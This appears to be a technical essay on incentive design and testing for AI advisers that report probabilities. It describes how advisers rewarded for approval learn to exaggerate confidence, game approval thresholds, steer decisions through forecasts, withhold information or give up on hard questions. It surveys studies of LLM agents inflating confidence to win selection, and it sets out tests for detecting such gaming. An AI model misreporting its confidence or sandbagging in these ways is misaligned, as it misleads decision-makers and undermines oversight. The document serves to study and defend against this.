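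A simplified calculation shows why silence can be best. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, the system disagrees with the radiologist, and its advice is right with probability $m$. If the radiologist accepts the advice with probability $r$, it raises the chance of a correct diagnosis by

$$r\,(2m-1).$$

At $m = 0.6$, the gain is 0.10 for a radiologist who accepts half of such advice and 0.04 for one who accepts a fifth. If reconsidering the case carries a penalty of 0.05, the system should advise only the first radiologist. Wolczynski and colleagues report that their method added more value than standard advisers and did not make decisions worse, but their tests combined real data with simulated human behaviour. The method also depends on a record of how each expert responds to advice, and this record may become outdated as the expert learns when to trust the system.

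In their framework, the stated confidence is meant to be the system's estimate of its chance of being right. If a developer rewarded a model for the decision's result and let it choose what confidence to state, it could learn to exaggerate because that leads the reader to better decisions. Suppose the advice is right with probability 0.7 and the radiologist accepts it with a probability equal to the stated confidence $q$. The gain is then $0.4q$, which is highest when the model states a confidence of 1. Diagnoses would improve at first, but the radiologist could no longer tell a 70% case from a 99% case.

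Adding a Brier penalty with weight $w$ moves the stated confidence that maximizes the adviser's reward to $0.7 + 0.2/w$, capped at 1. This is 0.9 at a weight of 1 and 0.75 at a weight of 4, but still 1 at the earlier weight of 0.05. That weight was enough when the decision-maker took the reports literally, because honest reports already led to the best action. Here the accuracy score has to outweigh the benefit of persuading a hesitant reader. A heavy weight is safe when the correct diagnosis becomes known whatever the radiologist decides. If only the result of the chosen treatment is visible, a heavy weight on the ordinary Brier score again rewards the adviser for steering the radiologist towards the treatment whose result is easier to predict.

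## Advisers that gain when their report is approved

If a radiologist is more likely to accept confident advice, an adviser has a reason to exaggerate, even when its reward depends only on the diagnosis. An adviser that gains from acceptance itself has a more direct reason. For example, an AI agent might report its chance of completing a task and ask for permission to proceed without human review. If its training rewards it both for accurate reports and for getting permission, only the reward for accuracy favours reporting the true probability.

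### An expert with a stake in the decision

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will hold a ceremony either in the park or in a banquet hall. She rents the hall if the local forecaster reports a high enough chance of rain. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and gets a small kickback if she rents it. Everyone will see whether it rains, so the forecaster will be scored whichever venue the mayor chooses, but under the Brier score the forecaster can still gain by overstating the chance of rain.

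Suppose the mayor's threshold is 0.5, the kickback is worth 0.04 in units of the Brier score, and the true chance of rain is 0.35. If the forecaster reports 0.35, the mayor holds the ceremony in the park. Reporting 0.5 worsens the expected score by $0.15^2$, or 0.0225, but earns the kickback, so the forecaster does better by lying. The same holds for any chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.5.

The mayor can remove the incentive by deducting 0.04 from the forecaster's payment whenever the mayor rents the hall. Boutilier calls such a payment a compensation rule, and proves that honesty is always optimal if and only if the payment is a proper score minus the expert's own benefit from the decision. If the benefit also depends on the weather, the deduction must depend on it too. The forecaster doesn't need to know the mayor's threshold in advance, only that the mayor will deduct the right amount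 for whichever decision the mayor makes.

A human forecaster might refuse to take part on these terms. The mayor could instead pay 0.04 extra when she chooses the park, which is more generous but creates the same incentives. Boutilier calculates how generous the payments must be for experts to take part. A developer training an AI adviser can ignore this problem, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change what the adviser learns.

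### How far the report drifts

Without compensation, the size of the lie depends on how the chance of approval changes with the report. Let $A(q)$ be the approval rule, which gives the chance of approval after a report of $q$. Let $\beta$ be the weight on the Brier score and $\gamma$ the adviser's benefit from approval. If the true probability is $p$, the expected reward is

$$-\beta(q-p)^2 + \gamma A(q),$$

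apart from a term that the report can't change. Where $A$ is smooth, the best report between 0 and 1 makes the derivative zero:

$$-2\beta(q-p) + \gamma A'(q) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = p + \frac{\gamma A'(q)}{2\beta}.$$

The report exceeds the truth by the benefit of approval ($\gamma$) times the slope of the approval rule ($A'$), divided by twice the accuracy weight ($\beta$). An overstatement of size $d$ loses only $\beta d^2$ in accuracy but gains roughly $\gamma A' d$ in approval, so a small enough overstatement always increases the adviser's total reward if the slope is positive. A benefit of 0.4 and a slope of 1 give the drift found earlier for the radiologist.

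Suppose the decision-maker approves with a probability equal to the report, so that the slope is 1 everywhere, and $\gamma/\beta$ is 0.09. Every report then rises by 0.045, except that the adviser reports 1 whenever the probability is above 0.955. A reader who knows the weights can subtract 0.045. For other scores, the score's curvature replaces the 2 in the formula. With the logarithmic score, the drift is $0.09\,q(1-q)$, which is about half as large in the middle and approaches zero near 0 and 1.

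Boutilier suggests that the decision-maker could reduce the incentive to lie by keeping the threshold secret. This works less well with a trained adviser, because it can learn a fixed threshold from thousands of rewards. The decision-maker can keep the threshold unpredictable by redrawing it for every case, but to the adviser this is the same as random approval. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the reports again rise by 0.045.

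He also suggests that choosing at random, with probabilities that change smoothly with the forecast, could restore honesty if the score is curved enough. But the formula shows that under a smooth score such as the Brier score, more curvature shrinks the drift, which disappears only where the slope of the approval rule is zero.

### Why sorting cases distorts the reports

Lovén and Tarkoma let the decision-maker choose the approval rule but not the score, and ask which rule gives the best decisions. In their main application, an AI adviser privately knows the chance $p$ that its proposed action will succeed. Suppose an approved action gains the decision-maker 3 if it succeeds and loses 2 if it fails, while refusing it gains nothing. The expected gain from approval is

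$$3p - 2(1-p) = 5(p - 0.4),$$

so the decision-maker wants to approve exactly the cases above the break-even probability of 0.4.

An adviser that gains from approval will report honestly in every case only if the chance of approval doesn't depend on its report. If that chance rises with the reported probability, whether gradually or in a jump, the adviser gains by misreporting in some cases. Any approval rule that uses the report to separate good cases from bad therefore causes some misreporting, however good the scoring rule is.

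If the chance of approval rises linearly with the report, the adviser inflates every report by the same amount. This is easy to correct, but the rule sorts cases poorly because the chance of approval still climbs gradually with $p$ instead of jumping from 0 to 1 at 0.4. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no linear rule is optimal, as long as approval isn't so valuable that an adviser would accept a lower score to get even a hopeless case approved.

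Rules that sort correctly cause a kind of misreporting that no reader can undo. With $\gamma/\beta$ at 0.09, a case just below 0.4 loses $\beta(q-0.4)^2$ by reporting $q$. To keep such cases out, the decision-maker must not approve a report of $q$ more often than

$$\frac{(q-0.4)^2}{0.09}.$$

This allows a report of 0.6 to be approved at most 44% of the time, and only reports of 0.7 or higher to be approved every time. But correct sorting requires that every case above 0.4 be approved every time. The adviser must therefore report at least 0.7 for all cases between 0.4 and 0.7, and it reports exactly 0.7 because exaggerating further gains it nothing.

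### A bar at 0.4 or at 0.7

The simplest approval rule is for the decision-maker to approve every report at or above a bar. If the bar is at the break-even probability of 0.4, cases with probabilities as low as 0.1 can be approved, because an adviser will exaggerate by up to $\sqrt{0.09} = 0.3$ to get approval. Raising the bar by 0.3, to 0.7, makes an adviser with a case at 0.4 exactly indifferent between honesty and exaggeration. Lovén and Tarkoma call the raised bar the reserve.

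| True probability | Report with bar at 0.4 | Decision | Report with bar at 0.7 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | refuse | 0.05 | refuse |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | approve | 0.20 | refuse |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | approve | 0.35 | refuse |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | approve | 0.70 | approve |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | approve | 0.70 | approve |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | approve | 0.80 | approve |

If cases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, perfect sorting earns the decision-maker 0.90 per case on average. The decision-maker earns this much with the bar at 0.7, but only 0.675 with the bar at 0.4. The right bar is the same for any other mix of cases, because it depends only on what the adviser would gain and lose by exaggerating a case at exactly 0.4.

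The reserve depends on the scoring rule. In general, it is the report at which the expected loss from misreporting a break-even case (the Bregman divergence) equals $\gamma/\beta$. With the logarithmic score and the same ratio of 0.09, the reserve is 0.61. A decision-maker who used 0.7 instead would refuse good cases with probabilities from 0.4 to about 0.5.

### Who can still use the reports

With the bar at 0.7, the decision-maker makes the same decisions as if she could see the true probabilities. The exaggeration harms only people who read the reports as probabilities. If cases are spread evenly, those reported at 0.7 succeed 55% of the time on average, and some have barely a 40% chance. An insurer that based its premiums on the reported risk of failure would charge for a 30% risk when the average risk is 45%.

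The insurer could learn to read 0.7 as 0.55, but it still couldn't distinguish a case at 0.41 from one at 0.69, because the reports no longer contain that information. Averaging the reports of several advisers doesn't help either if they all exaggerate for the same reason, because their errors don't cancel.

Lovén and Tarkoma therefore distinguish two uses of a report. In the first, the report is used only to decide on approval, as when a marketplace admits sellers on a self-reported score and then discards the score. A corrected approval bar is enough in this case. In the second, someone acts on the number itself, as when a clinician reads a triage score, so the report has to be honest.

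### What the corrected bar assumes

The decision-maker needs to know $\gamma/\beta$, which depends on how the adviser was trained. If the true ratio is 0.04 instead of 0.09, the adviser exaggerates by at most 0.2, and a decision-maker who sets the bar at 0.7 rejects good cases between 0.4 and 0.5. If the ratio is 0.16, the same bar lets through bad cases down to 0.3. A developer who set the reward weights may know the ratio, but a customer who buys the finished adviser probably doesn't.

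The benefit of approval must also be small enough that $\gamma/\beta$ is at most 0.36. Above that, no bar can keep out every bad case, because even a report of 1 lowers the adviser's expected score by only $0.6^2 = 0.36$ in the break-even case. At a ratio of 0.49, for example, the adviser would report 1 for cases with probabilities as low as 0.3. The decision-maker could restore the cut-off at 0.4 by approving reports of 1 only 73% of the time and refusing all others, but she would then turn away more than a quarter of the good cases.

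A policy gradient may also fail to find the report that earns the adviser the most. Suppose the true probability is 0.5, the bar is at 0.7 and $\beta$ is 1. Compared with an honest report, reporting 0.6 lowers the expected reward by 0.01 and reporting 0.69 lowers it by 0.036, but reporting 0.7 raises it by 0.05. An adviser that improves in small steps could therefore stay honest, just as some of the simulated urn advisers never found the larger lie. If the adviser reported honestly in every case, a decision-maker using the 0.7 bar would refuse all the good cases below 0.7 and earn 0.675, the same as with the uncorrected bar and a fully optimising adviser.

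A gradual rule avoids this difficulty. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the decision-maker can sort cases equally well by approving a report $q$ between 0.4 and 0.7 with probability $(q-0.4)^2/0.09$, the highest approval probability that still keeps bad cases out. For the case at 0.5, the expected reward rises steadily from 0.01 at the honest report to 0.03 at 0.6 and 0.05 at 0.7, so training in small steps leads the adviser to report 0.7. For a case at 0.3, every exaggeration lowers the reward.

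The gradual rule also suits organisations that can't switch from refusal to approval at a single point. Its steepest slope is 6.7, and Lovén and Tarkoma show that no continuous rule with a lower maximum slope can sort perfectly. If the slope is capped at 6 instead, the decision-maker's average payoff need not fall by more than 0.02%.

Finally, the model covers a single decision about a yes/no outcome, with evidence that can be summarised in one number. Real advisers often report on several risks at once. They also make many requests, so the threat of losing permission in future could discourage them from exaggerating. The score must also apply to refused cases, which may be possible if a person carries out the task instead. If nobody learns how refused cases would have turned out, the adviser can again influence the decision to avoid being scored.

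### Comparing the remedies

The table below uses the same evenly spread cases, the Brier score and an adviser that always finds its best report.

| Approval rule and reward | Decision-maker's average payoff | Largest misreport |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 0.50 | 0 |
| Bar at 0.4 | 0.675 | 0.30 |
| Approve with probability equal to the report | 0.69 | 0.045 |
| Bar at 0.4, accuracy weight nine times as large | 0.875 | 0.10 |
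| Bar at 0.4, benefit of approval deducted | 0.90 | 0 |
| Bar at 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Approving everything is one way to ignore the report. Ignoring it makes the adviser honest, but the decision then doesn't use the adviser's evidence. The reports may still be useful to others. For instance, a hospital could decide on treatment using one adviser and give a second adviser's reports only to researchers.

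A heavier accuracy weight improves both the decisions and the reports, but slowly. With a bar, the largest misreport is $\sqrt{\gamma/\beta}$, so reducing it from 0.3 to 0.01 takes an accuracy weight 900 times as large. At any finite weight, the adviser still gains from some lies near the bar. A heavier weight works well with a corrected bar. At nine times the original weight, a bar at 0.5 sorts perfectly, and no report is more than 0.1 too high.

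Deducting the benefit of approval is the only remedy in the table that gives both perfect sorting and honest reports. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a reward that elicits honest reports must always take Boutilier's form, a proper score minus exactly $\gamma$ when the report is approved. A developer who added the approval bonus to the reward can remove it. Removing the benefit is harder if it is hidden in a reward learned from human ratings, or if a customer is using an adviser that another company trained.

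Even a small error in the deduction matters, because the largest worthwhile misreport is the square root of that error. If the benefit is 0.09 and the developer deducts 0.08, the remaining 0.01 still rewards exaggerating by up to 0.1. The deduction removes eight ninths of the benefit but only two thirds of the largest misreport. If the developer deducts 0.10, the adviser prefers refusal, and it reports just below the bar when its probability is between 0.4 and 0.5. Boutilier proves more general bounds with the same square root, and suggests making the score more sharply curved near the decision-maker's thresholds, where misreports do the most damage.

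### Language models with an incentive to exaggerate

To show strategic drift, an experiment has to hold the adviser's belief fixed, vary what the adviser gains from approval, and find that the report changes. A model that reports 90% and is right 70% of the time may be overconfident rather than strategic. Two studies from October 2026 meet this standard, but both described the incentives in prompts rather than training the models on them.

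*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied groups of six language-model agents in which a coordinator uses only the two contributions with the highest stated confidence. The researchers fixed each agent's contribution, evidence and initial confidence, then asked for a new confidence report under different stated payoffs. When agents stood to gain only from being selected, their stated confidence rose by 0.218 compared with a neutral request, and 95.8% of the eligible agents crossed the cut-off for selection. Adding a Brier score to the payoff reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. Because the rise is measured against a neutral request, it is a response to the incentive rather than ordinary variation between two answers to the same question.

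Zhou and colleagues also tested compensation. They gave the agents a calculator that listed the expected payoff of each possible report, but let them choose what to report. With the Brier score and no compensation, the reports were off by 0.325 on average, and 75.3% of agents crossed the cut-off. Deducting the benefit of selection, as Boutilier proposed, reduced these figures to 0.007 and 2.1%. A more elaborate mechanism, which also charges each agent for the value of the contributions it displaces, reduced crossings to 0.8%. However, its final selection matched the one that honest reports would produce only 85.5% of the time, against 92.5% with the simpler deduction. These results show that compensation works when agents know each report's exact expected payoff and the designer knows the exact benefit of selection.

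Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, removed the accuracy score. An agent earns a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds, and only the risk of losing the user's trust discourages bluffing. In their mathematical model, honest reporting is never an equilibrium. If users expected honesty, they would blame a failure after a confident report on bad luck, so bluffing would not damage the agent's reputation.

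Arghal and colleagues then gave the agent's role to a language model and told it the true probability of success for each task. It claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. Because it had the true probabilities, overconfidence can't explain this. They calculate that such reporting eliminates 68% of the gains from delegation. Most of that loss (71%) comes from information missing from the reports, so even a user who knew exactly how the agent misreports couldn't recover it, just as a reader who sees 0.7 on every report can't tell which tasks are more likely to succeed.

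### Training on human approval

The closest training experiment is Sahoo's study from April 2026, which rewarded a model for agreeing with users' mistakes. It compared three versions of Qwen3-8B: one with no further training, one trained on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers, and one trained with GRPO for 750 steps. The third version received a reward of 1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, $-1$ for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident wording. The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, biology, physics, history and moral scenarios.

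| Version | Calibration error | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 | 55.6% |
| Trained on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 | 53.9% |
| Trained to agree | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 | 54.9% |

The differences are tiny and not statistically significant ($p = 0.38$ against the untrained model and 0.41 against the other trained one), although the paper's title refers to "calibration collapse". The intervals are wide enough that the study could have missed a modest effect. The training may also have been too weak. Before training, the model corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that this resistance limited the effect.

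How the experiment measured confidence is a larger problem for the question of drift. Sahoo read the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to options A to D, but the reward was for what the model wrote. A model could learn to write "I'm certain you're right" without changing those probabilities. That would be strategic drift, because the model's statement would move away from its belief. The experiment therefore can't rule out drift, and a clear rise in calibration error wouldn't have shown drift either.

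Sahoo also corrected each model's probabilities using 200 of the questions and tested the correction on the other 800. The calibration error fell to 0.042 for the model trained to agree and 0.037 for the one trained on correct answers. Sahoo takes the gap as a sign of lasting damage, but the untrained model had an error of 0.060 after the same correction, so this evidence is very weak.

Other studies examine reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a reward model is trained to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model rates highly. According to *Rewarding Doubt* (2025), Leng and colleagues found in 2024 that standard reward models give higher ratings to answers that state high confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that this tendency holds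 whether or not the answer is correct, and that it makes the trained models overconfident. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that the tendency comes from human raters, who mark down answers that admit uncertainty.

In the drift formula, such a reward model is an approval rule that rewards higher reports, with little or no scoring rule to counteract it. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the best report is 1 for every case. To correct this, Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to favour confidence only when the answer is correct, which in effect increases $\beta$.

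This is a plausible reason why approval would cause exaggeration, but overconfidence isn't clear evidence of strategy, because other features of training also produce it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a finding by Xie and colleagues that models trained with PPO, GRPO or DPO become overconfident, while supervised training tends to leave them calibrated. Standard GRPO pushes reports towards 0 and 1 even when the reward is a strictly proper score and no approval is involved, so comparing training methods can't isolate the effect of approval.

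*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) supports the simpler explanation. It traces much of the inflated confidence in several models to a small set of internal components that respond little to whether the answer is correct. Adjusting ten of them improved calibration considerably. This looks more like a fixed habit of sounding sure than a calculation of the value of approval. The models had all been post-trained, and the paper leaves open whether human feedback created the habit or strengthened an existing one.

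*Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer to measuring drift because it compares a model's claims with its internal beliefs, before and after RLHF. Its index is near 1 when the claims are largely independent of the beliefs and near 0 when they follow them closely. The index could reveal a model that claims success regardless of the evidence. But an adviser that raised every report by 0.045 would still score near 0, since its reports would rise and fall exactly with its beliefs. To detect such drift, an experimenter would have to train the same model under approval rules with different slopes and compare the reports, which none of these studies did.

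## Testing a trained adviser

A developer with one finished adviser can't easily retrain it under several approval rules, but can compare its reports with what happened. It makes sense to test calibration first, then usefulness, then gaming, because an adviser can pass one test and still fail the next. The test cases must be new to the adviser, and its weights must stay fixed during the test.

### Calibration

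A reliability plot sorts the reports into bins and shows, for each bin, the average report and the fraction of events that happened. A calibrated adviser's points lie near the diagonal, and the way points depart from it can suggest the cause. If the adviser pushes its reports too far towards 0 and 1, as it does after training with group normalisation, its points fall below the diagonal on the right and above it on the left. If it inflates every report to win approval, all its points fall below the diagonal. Tan and colleagues also print the number of answers in each bin, so that readers don't put too much weight on a point based on only a few.

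Expected calibration error averages the gaps between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of reports in each bin. Suppose that five of ten patients are ill, four among the first five and one among the last five, and compare three advisers:

| Reports for first five / last five | Calibration error | Brier penalty | Miscalibration | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
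| 0.8 / 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The adviser that reports 0.9 or 0.1 has the worst calibration error of the three. However, it separates the patients as well as the second adviser does, while the constant adviser doesn't separate them at all.

The last two columns come from splitting the Brier penalty. Group the cases by report, and let $n_k$ be the number of cases with report $q_k$, $\bar y_k$ the fraction of those cases in which the event happened, and $\bar y$ the fraction among all $N$ cases. Then

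$$\text{penalty} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(q_k-\bar y_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2 \;+\; \bar y(1-\bar y).$$

The first sum measures miscalibration and the second measures informativeness. The last term, 0.25 here, depends only on the cases, so it is the same for every adviser. The split is exact if all the reports in each group are equal, and approximate otherwise.

Calibration error also depends heavily on the bins. With a single bin from 0 to 1, the third adviser's average report is 0.5 and half the patients are ill, so its error falls from 0.10 to 0. Very narrow bins can make the error too large. If the second adviser's reports differed slightly from patient to patient and each had its own bin, every gap would be the difference between a report near 0.8 or 0.2 and a single outcome of 0 or 1. The calibration error would then be about 0.32, even though the adviser is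 well calibrated.

Even with sensible bins, chance alone produces some calibration error. A perfectly calibrated adviser with 1,000 reports spread evenly over ten bins would have an average error of about 0.03. To estimate this error for a particular test set, a developer can simulate outcomes that happen with exactly the reported probabilities, compute the calibration error, and repeat this many times. An observed error within the usual simulated range is not evidence of miscalibration.

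### Payoff across thresholds

The next step is to calculate what the decision-maker would lose by acting on the reports. With the earlier losses of $c$ for treating a healthy patient and $1-c$ for failing to treat an ill one, where $c$ is the clinic's threshold, the three advisers lead to these average losses per patient:

| Threshold | Always 0.5 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.9 or 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.100 |
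| 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.70 | 0.150 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.100 |
| Average over all thresholds | 0.125 | 0.080 | 0.085 |

The constant adviser has no value at any threshold, because a clinic that knows only that half its patients are ill would make the same decisions without it. The exaggerating adviser is as good as the calibrated one at thresholds of 0.30 and 0.70, but worse than no adviser at 0.15 and 0.85. Its average does not show this, so a developer should check its performance at the thresholds the decision-maker will use.

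Replacing each report with the observed frequency in its group and deciding again shows how much of a loss comes from miscalibration. At a threshold of 0.85, replacing 0.9 with 0.8 lowers the loss from 0.100 to 0.075. The difference is the decision-maker's swap regret, the amount by which it could have lowered its loss by consistently swapping one action for another. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, a 2026 paper on calibration measures, restates the classical result that reports are perfectly calibrated if and only if nobody who acts on them has any swap regret, whatever the decision.

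Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, turn this into a single number, the Calibration Decision Loss. It is the largest swap regret across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1. According to *Persuasive Calibration* (2025), this loss is at most twice the expected calibration error. For the exaggerating adviser, that bound caps the loss at 0.2 per patient. The worst treatment threshold in the example, just below 0.9, loses 0.05. The measure is useful when the developer doesn't know who will use the reports. But the constant adviser gets a perfect score on it too, so it can't replace the table of total losses.

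### Confidence and the decision to answer

When a model states its confidence in an answer, the user must decide whether to accept that answer. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) scores this decision with the Behavioral Alignment Score, which is the equal-weights reward from the exam scheme used as a test. A stated confidence of $q$ scores $q$ if the answer is correct and $q + \ln(1-q)$ if it is wrong. A model that always states a confidence of 0 scores 0, and a negative score means that users with a typical spread of thresholds would do better to ignore the model.

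Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had nearly equal accuracy (19.4% and 20.2%) and calibration error (68.1 and 68.8 percentage points), but their BAS values were −2.97 and −1.26. Llama stated confidence close to 100% for more of its wrong answers than Mistral did, and these answers hurt users who accept an answer only when it seems almost certain.

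They also recalibrated some models with isotonic regression, which uses separate questions to learn how to convert each stated confidence into a more accurate one without changing the order. Llama's calibration error fell to 1.5 points and its BAS rose to 0.024. By comparison, a model that was right 19.4% of the time and stated 19.4% for every answer would score 0.020. Recalibration removed the harm from Llama's overconfidence, but the resulting confidences did almost nothing to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

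*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) points out that one wrong answer with near-certain confidence can dominate a BAS result. A wrong answer scores −5.9 at a confidence of 99.9%, −8.2 at 99.99% and minus infinity at 100%. A tester therefore has to cap the confidences, and the choice of cap can affect which of two models looks better. Weighting the thresholds, which Wu and colleagues suggest for applications with known risks, would avoid this problem if no user needs near-certainty.

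### Signs of gaming

An adviser that gives up on hard questions and states a confidence of 0 is perfectly calibrated, so detecting this behavior requires tests that measure more than calibration. Some of these tests have been published, and others follow from the theory but still need to be tried.

| Sign | Likely fault | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy than a model trained for correctness alone, especially on hard questions | Giving up on purpose | Experiments by Tan and colleagues |
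| Many wrong answers with confidence near 0 | Giving up on purpose | Example outputs from Tan and colleagues; the comparison described below is inferred |
| Reports bunched at or just above a threshold | Exaggerating to win approval | Theory by Lovén and Tarkoma |
| Reports that move with the threshold or the stakes while the evidence stays the same | Responding to incentives | Experiments by Zhou and colleagues with prompted models; inferred for trained advisers |
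| A report on one option that moves when only the evidence about another changes | Steering the decision | Inferred from the urn simulations |
| Wrong forecasts for actions that the decision-maker rarely takes | Steering, or too little feedback | Inferred from the theory of random choice |

The accuracy comparison needs a breakdown by difficulty. If a tenth of the questions are hard and the comparison model gets a fifth of those right, an adviser that gives up on all of them but otherwise matches that model scores only two percentage points lower overall. Lower accuracy doesn't prove gaming, because a reward can weaken the incentive to answer well without ever favoring a deliberate error.

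Low confidence helps to distinguish these cases, but an honest adviser also reports low confidence when it has no idea. A developer can collect the questions on which the adviser's confidence was below 5% and give them to the model trained only for correctness. If that model gets 20% of them right, the adviser probably gave up on questions it could sometimes have answered. If it gets almost none right, the adviser's low confidence was justified.

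Bunching is easiest to see by counting how often the adviser reports each probability. In the earlier example with an approval bar at 0.7, about 300 of 1,000 evenly spread cases get a report of exactly 0.7, and none get one between 0.4 and 0.7. An honest adviser whose beliefs vary smoothly wouldn't produce such a spike. But a language model might produce one just because it tends to report round numbers, so the developer should move the bar to 0.63 and see whether the spike moves with it.

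The most direct test is to give the adviser the same case twice with different thresholds or stakes. The developer should assign these at random, because otherwise they can carry information about the case. For instance, a hospital might use a lower threshold for patients who already look sicker. If the reported probabilities differ by more than they do between identical runs, something other than the evidence is affecting them.

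The test can miss an adviser trained under one fixed threshold, because the adviser may have learned to report at least 0.7 for every promising case, regardless of any threshold in the prompt. The signs of this are the spike in its reports and a sharp dip at 0.7 in its reliability plot.

### Forecasts for actions not taken

If the decision-maker always takes the action that looks best, ordinary tests check only the forecasts for the actions taken. The adviser that lied about urn B to get urn A opened would have a flawless record, because its report on A was accurate.

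In a simulator, the developer can open both urns. With real decisions, the decision-maker has to take some lower-ranked actions at random, and the developer should plot the forecasts for those actions separately. If all the forecasts were plotted together, the 90% of rounds in which the decision-maker opened the favoured urn would hide most of the error. The decision-maker needs to choose at random only during the test, as long as the results don't feed back into the adviser's training.

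A clinic may agree to choose at random only between treatments with similar forecasts. This is easier to defend, but it leaves the worst lies untested. If the adviser falsely gives a good treatment a 5% chance of success, its forecast will be too far below the highest one for the clinic to try it.

### How many outcomes a test needs

Lovén and Tarkoma show that detecting an inflation of size $d$ takes on the order of $1/d^2$ outcomes, and that no cleverer analysis of the same outcomes can improve on this rate. The exact number depends on the error rates that the tester accepts. Over $n$ independent cases with true probability $p$, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. To limit false alarms to 5% and still catch a real inflation 80% of the time, $d$ has to be about 2.8 times as large as this, so

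$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,p(1-p)}{d^2}.$$

| Inflation | Outcomes needed at $p = 0.5$ | Outcomes needed at $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 196 | 71 |
| 0.05 | 784 | 282 |
| 0.02 | 4,900 | 1,764 |
| 0.01 | 19,600 | 7,056 |

So an inflation of 0.05 takes roughly 800 outcomes to detect. A test with 230 yes/no events, the number in Forecast-Dojo, would reliably detect an average inflation only if it were about 0.09 or more.

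These numbers are for one average over all the cases. To check each of ten bins to the same precision, a developer needs that many outcomes in every bin, or nearly 8,000 in total for an inflation of 0.05. An average can also miss exaggeration in both directions. Tan and colleagues measure calibration bias as accuracy minus average confidence, and a similar measure for the clinic's exaggerating adviser would be zero, because the errors in its reports of 0.9 and 0.1 cancel. Testing the reports above one half separately from those below it avoids this cancellation.

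Forecasts about lower-ranked actions can be tested only in rounds where the decision-maker takes those actions. If that happens 10% of the time, collecting 800 outcomes requires 8,000 rounds. Outcomes that share a cause also provide less evidence than independent ones, as with the thousand football plays that came from only ten games.

Comparing two reports on the same case takes much less data because it doesn't require outcomes. If repeated reports on one case vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 63 pairs are enough to detect an average shift of 0.05 between two thresholds.

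### When the cases change

A good test result applies to cases like those in the test. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o had a calibration error of 3.5 percentage points on medical exam questions and 70.5 on SimpleQA. RLCR's calibration also got worse outside its training data. Recalibration doesn't remove this problem. Wu and colleagues note that its success depends on how well the validation questions represent the cases in use.

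If only the base rate changes, a developer can correct for it. Suppose half the cases in training were positive, as in Bereket and Leskovec's balanced gene data, but only 5% are positive in use. A report of 0.9 means odds of 9:1. The prior odds have fallen from 1:1 to 1:19, so the correct odds are 9:19, or a probability of 0.32. A clinic that acted on the uncorrected 0.9 would treat many healthy people.

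This correction assumes that new positive cases look like the old positive cases, and new negative cases like the old negative ones. A new scanner or a new kind of patient can make that assumption false. The only remedy then is to collect new outcomes where the adviser is in use. The developer should also repeat the gaming tests whenever the decision-maker changes the threshold, since the adviser may have had no incentive to misreport under the old one.

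### Truthfulness and honesty

Even a large, well-designed test of outcomes shows only that the reported probabilities match how often events happen. These probabilities may still differ from what the model internally represents. For example, recalibration can make a model's stated confidences accurate without changing anything inside the model.

An adviser can also withhold information and remain calibrated. Suppose its internal state clearly distinguishes a red ball from a blue one, but it reports 0.5 for every urn. Its reports are perfectly calibrated and identical to those of an adviser that was never shown a ball. A strictly proper reward would penalise this during training, but a tester who doesn't know what evidence the adviser had can't detect it from the reports and outcomes.

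*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes honesty from truthfulness for models that give a single answer instead of a probability. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the model's own beliefs. In the paper's example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When a linesman makes a mistake and the referee repeats it, the call is honest but not truthful. The same is true when the linesmen are perfect but the referee wrongly believes they have taken bribes and overrules them.

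They prove that truthful and honest behaviour coincide under two main conditions. The model's evidence must be enough to identify the correct answer practically every time, which rules out the first referee. The model must also be capable enough to use that evidence properly, which rules out the suspicious one. The proof also assumes that the answer doesn't affect what determines its reward.

An AI adviser often fails to meet these conditions. After one red ball is drawn, there is still a one in three chance that the urn is bad, so even an ideal adviser's best guess is often wrong. And when the decision-maker acts on the report and sees only the result of that action, the report affects what determines the reward. Rewarding correct answers can still favour honesty when the evidence is incomplete, because a model maximises its expected reward by giving the answer to which it assigns the highest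 probability. But this describes only the best policy in training, and the model may behave differently elsewhere.

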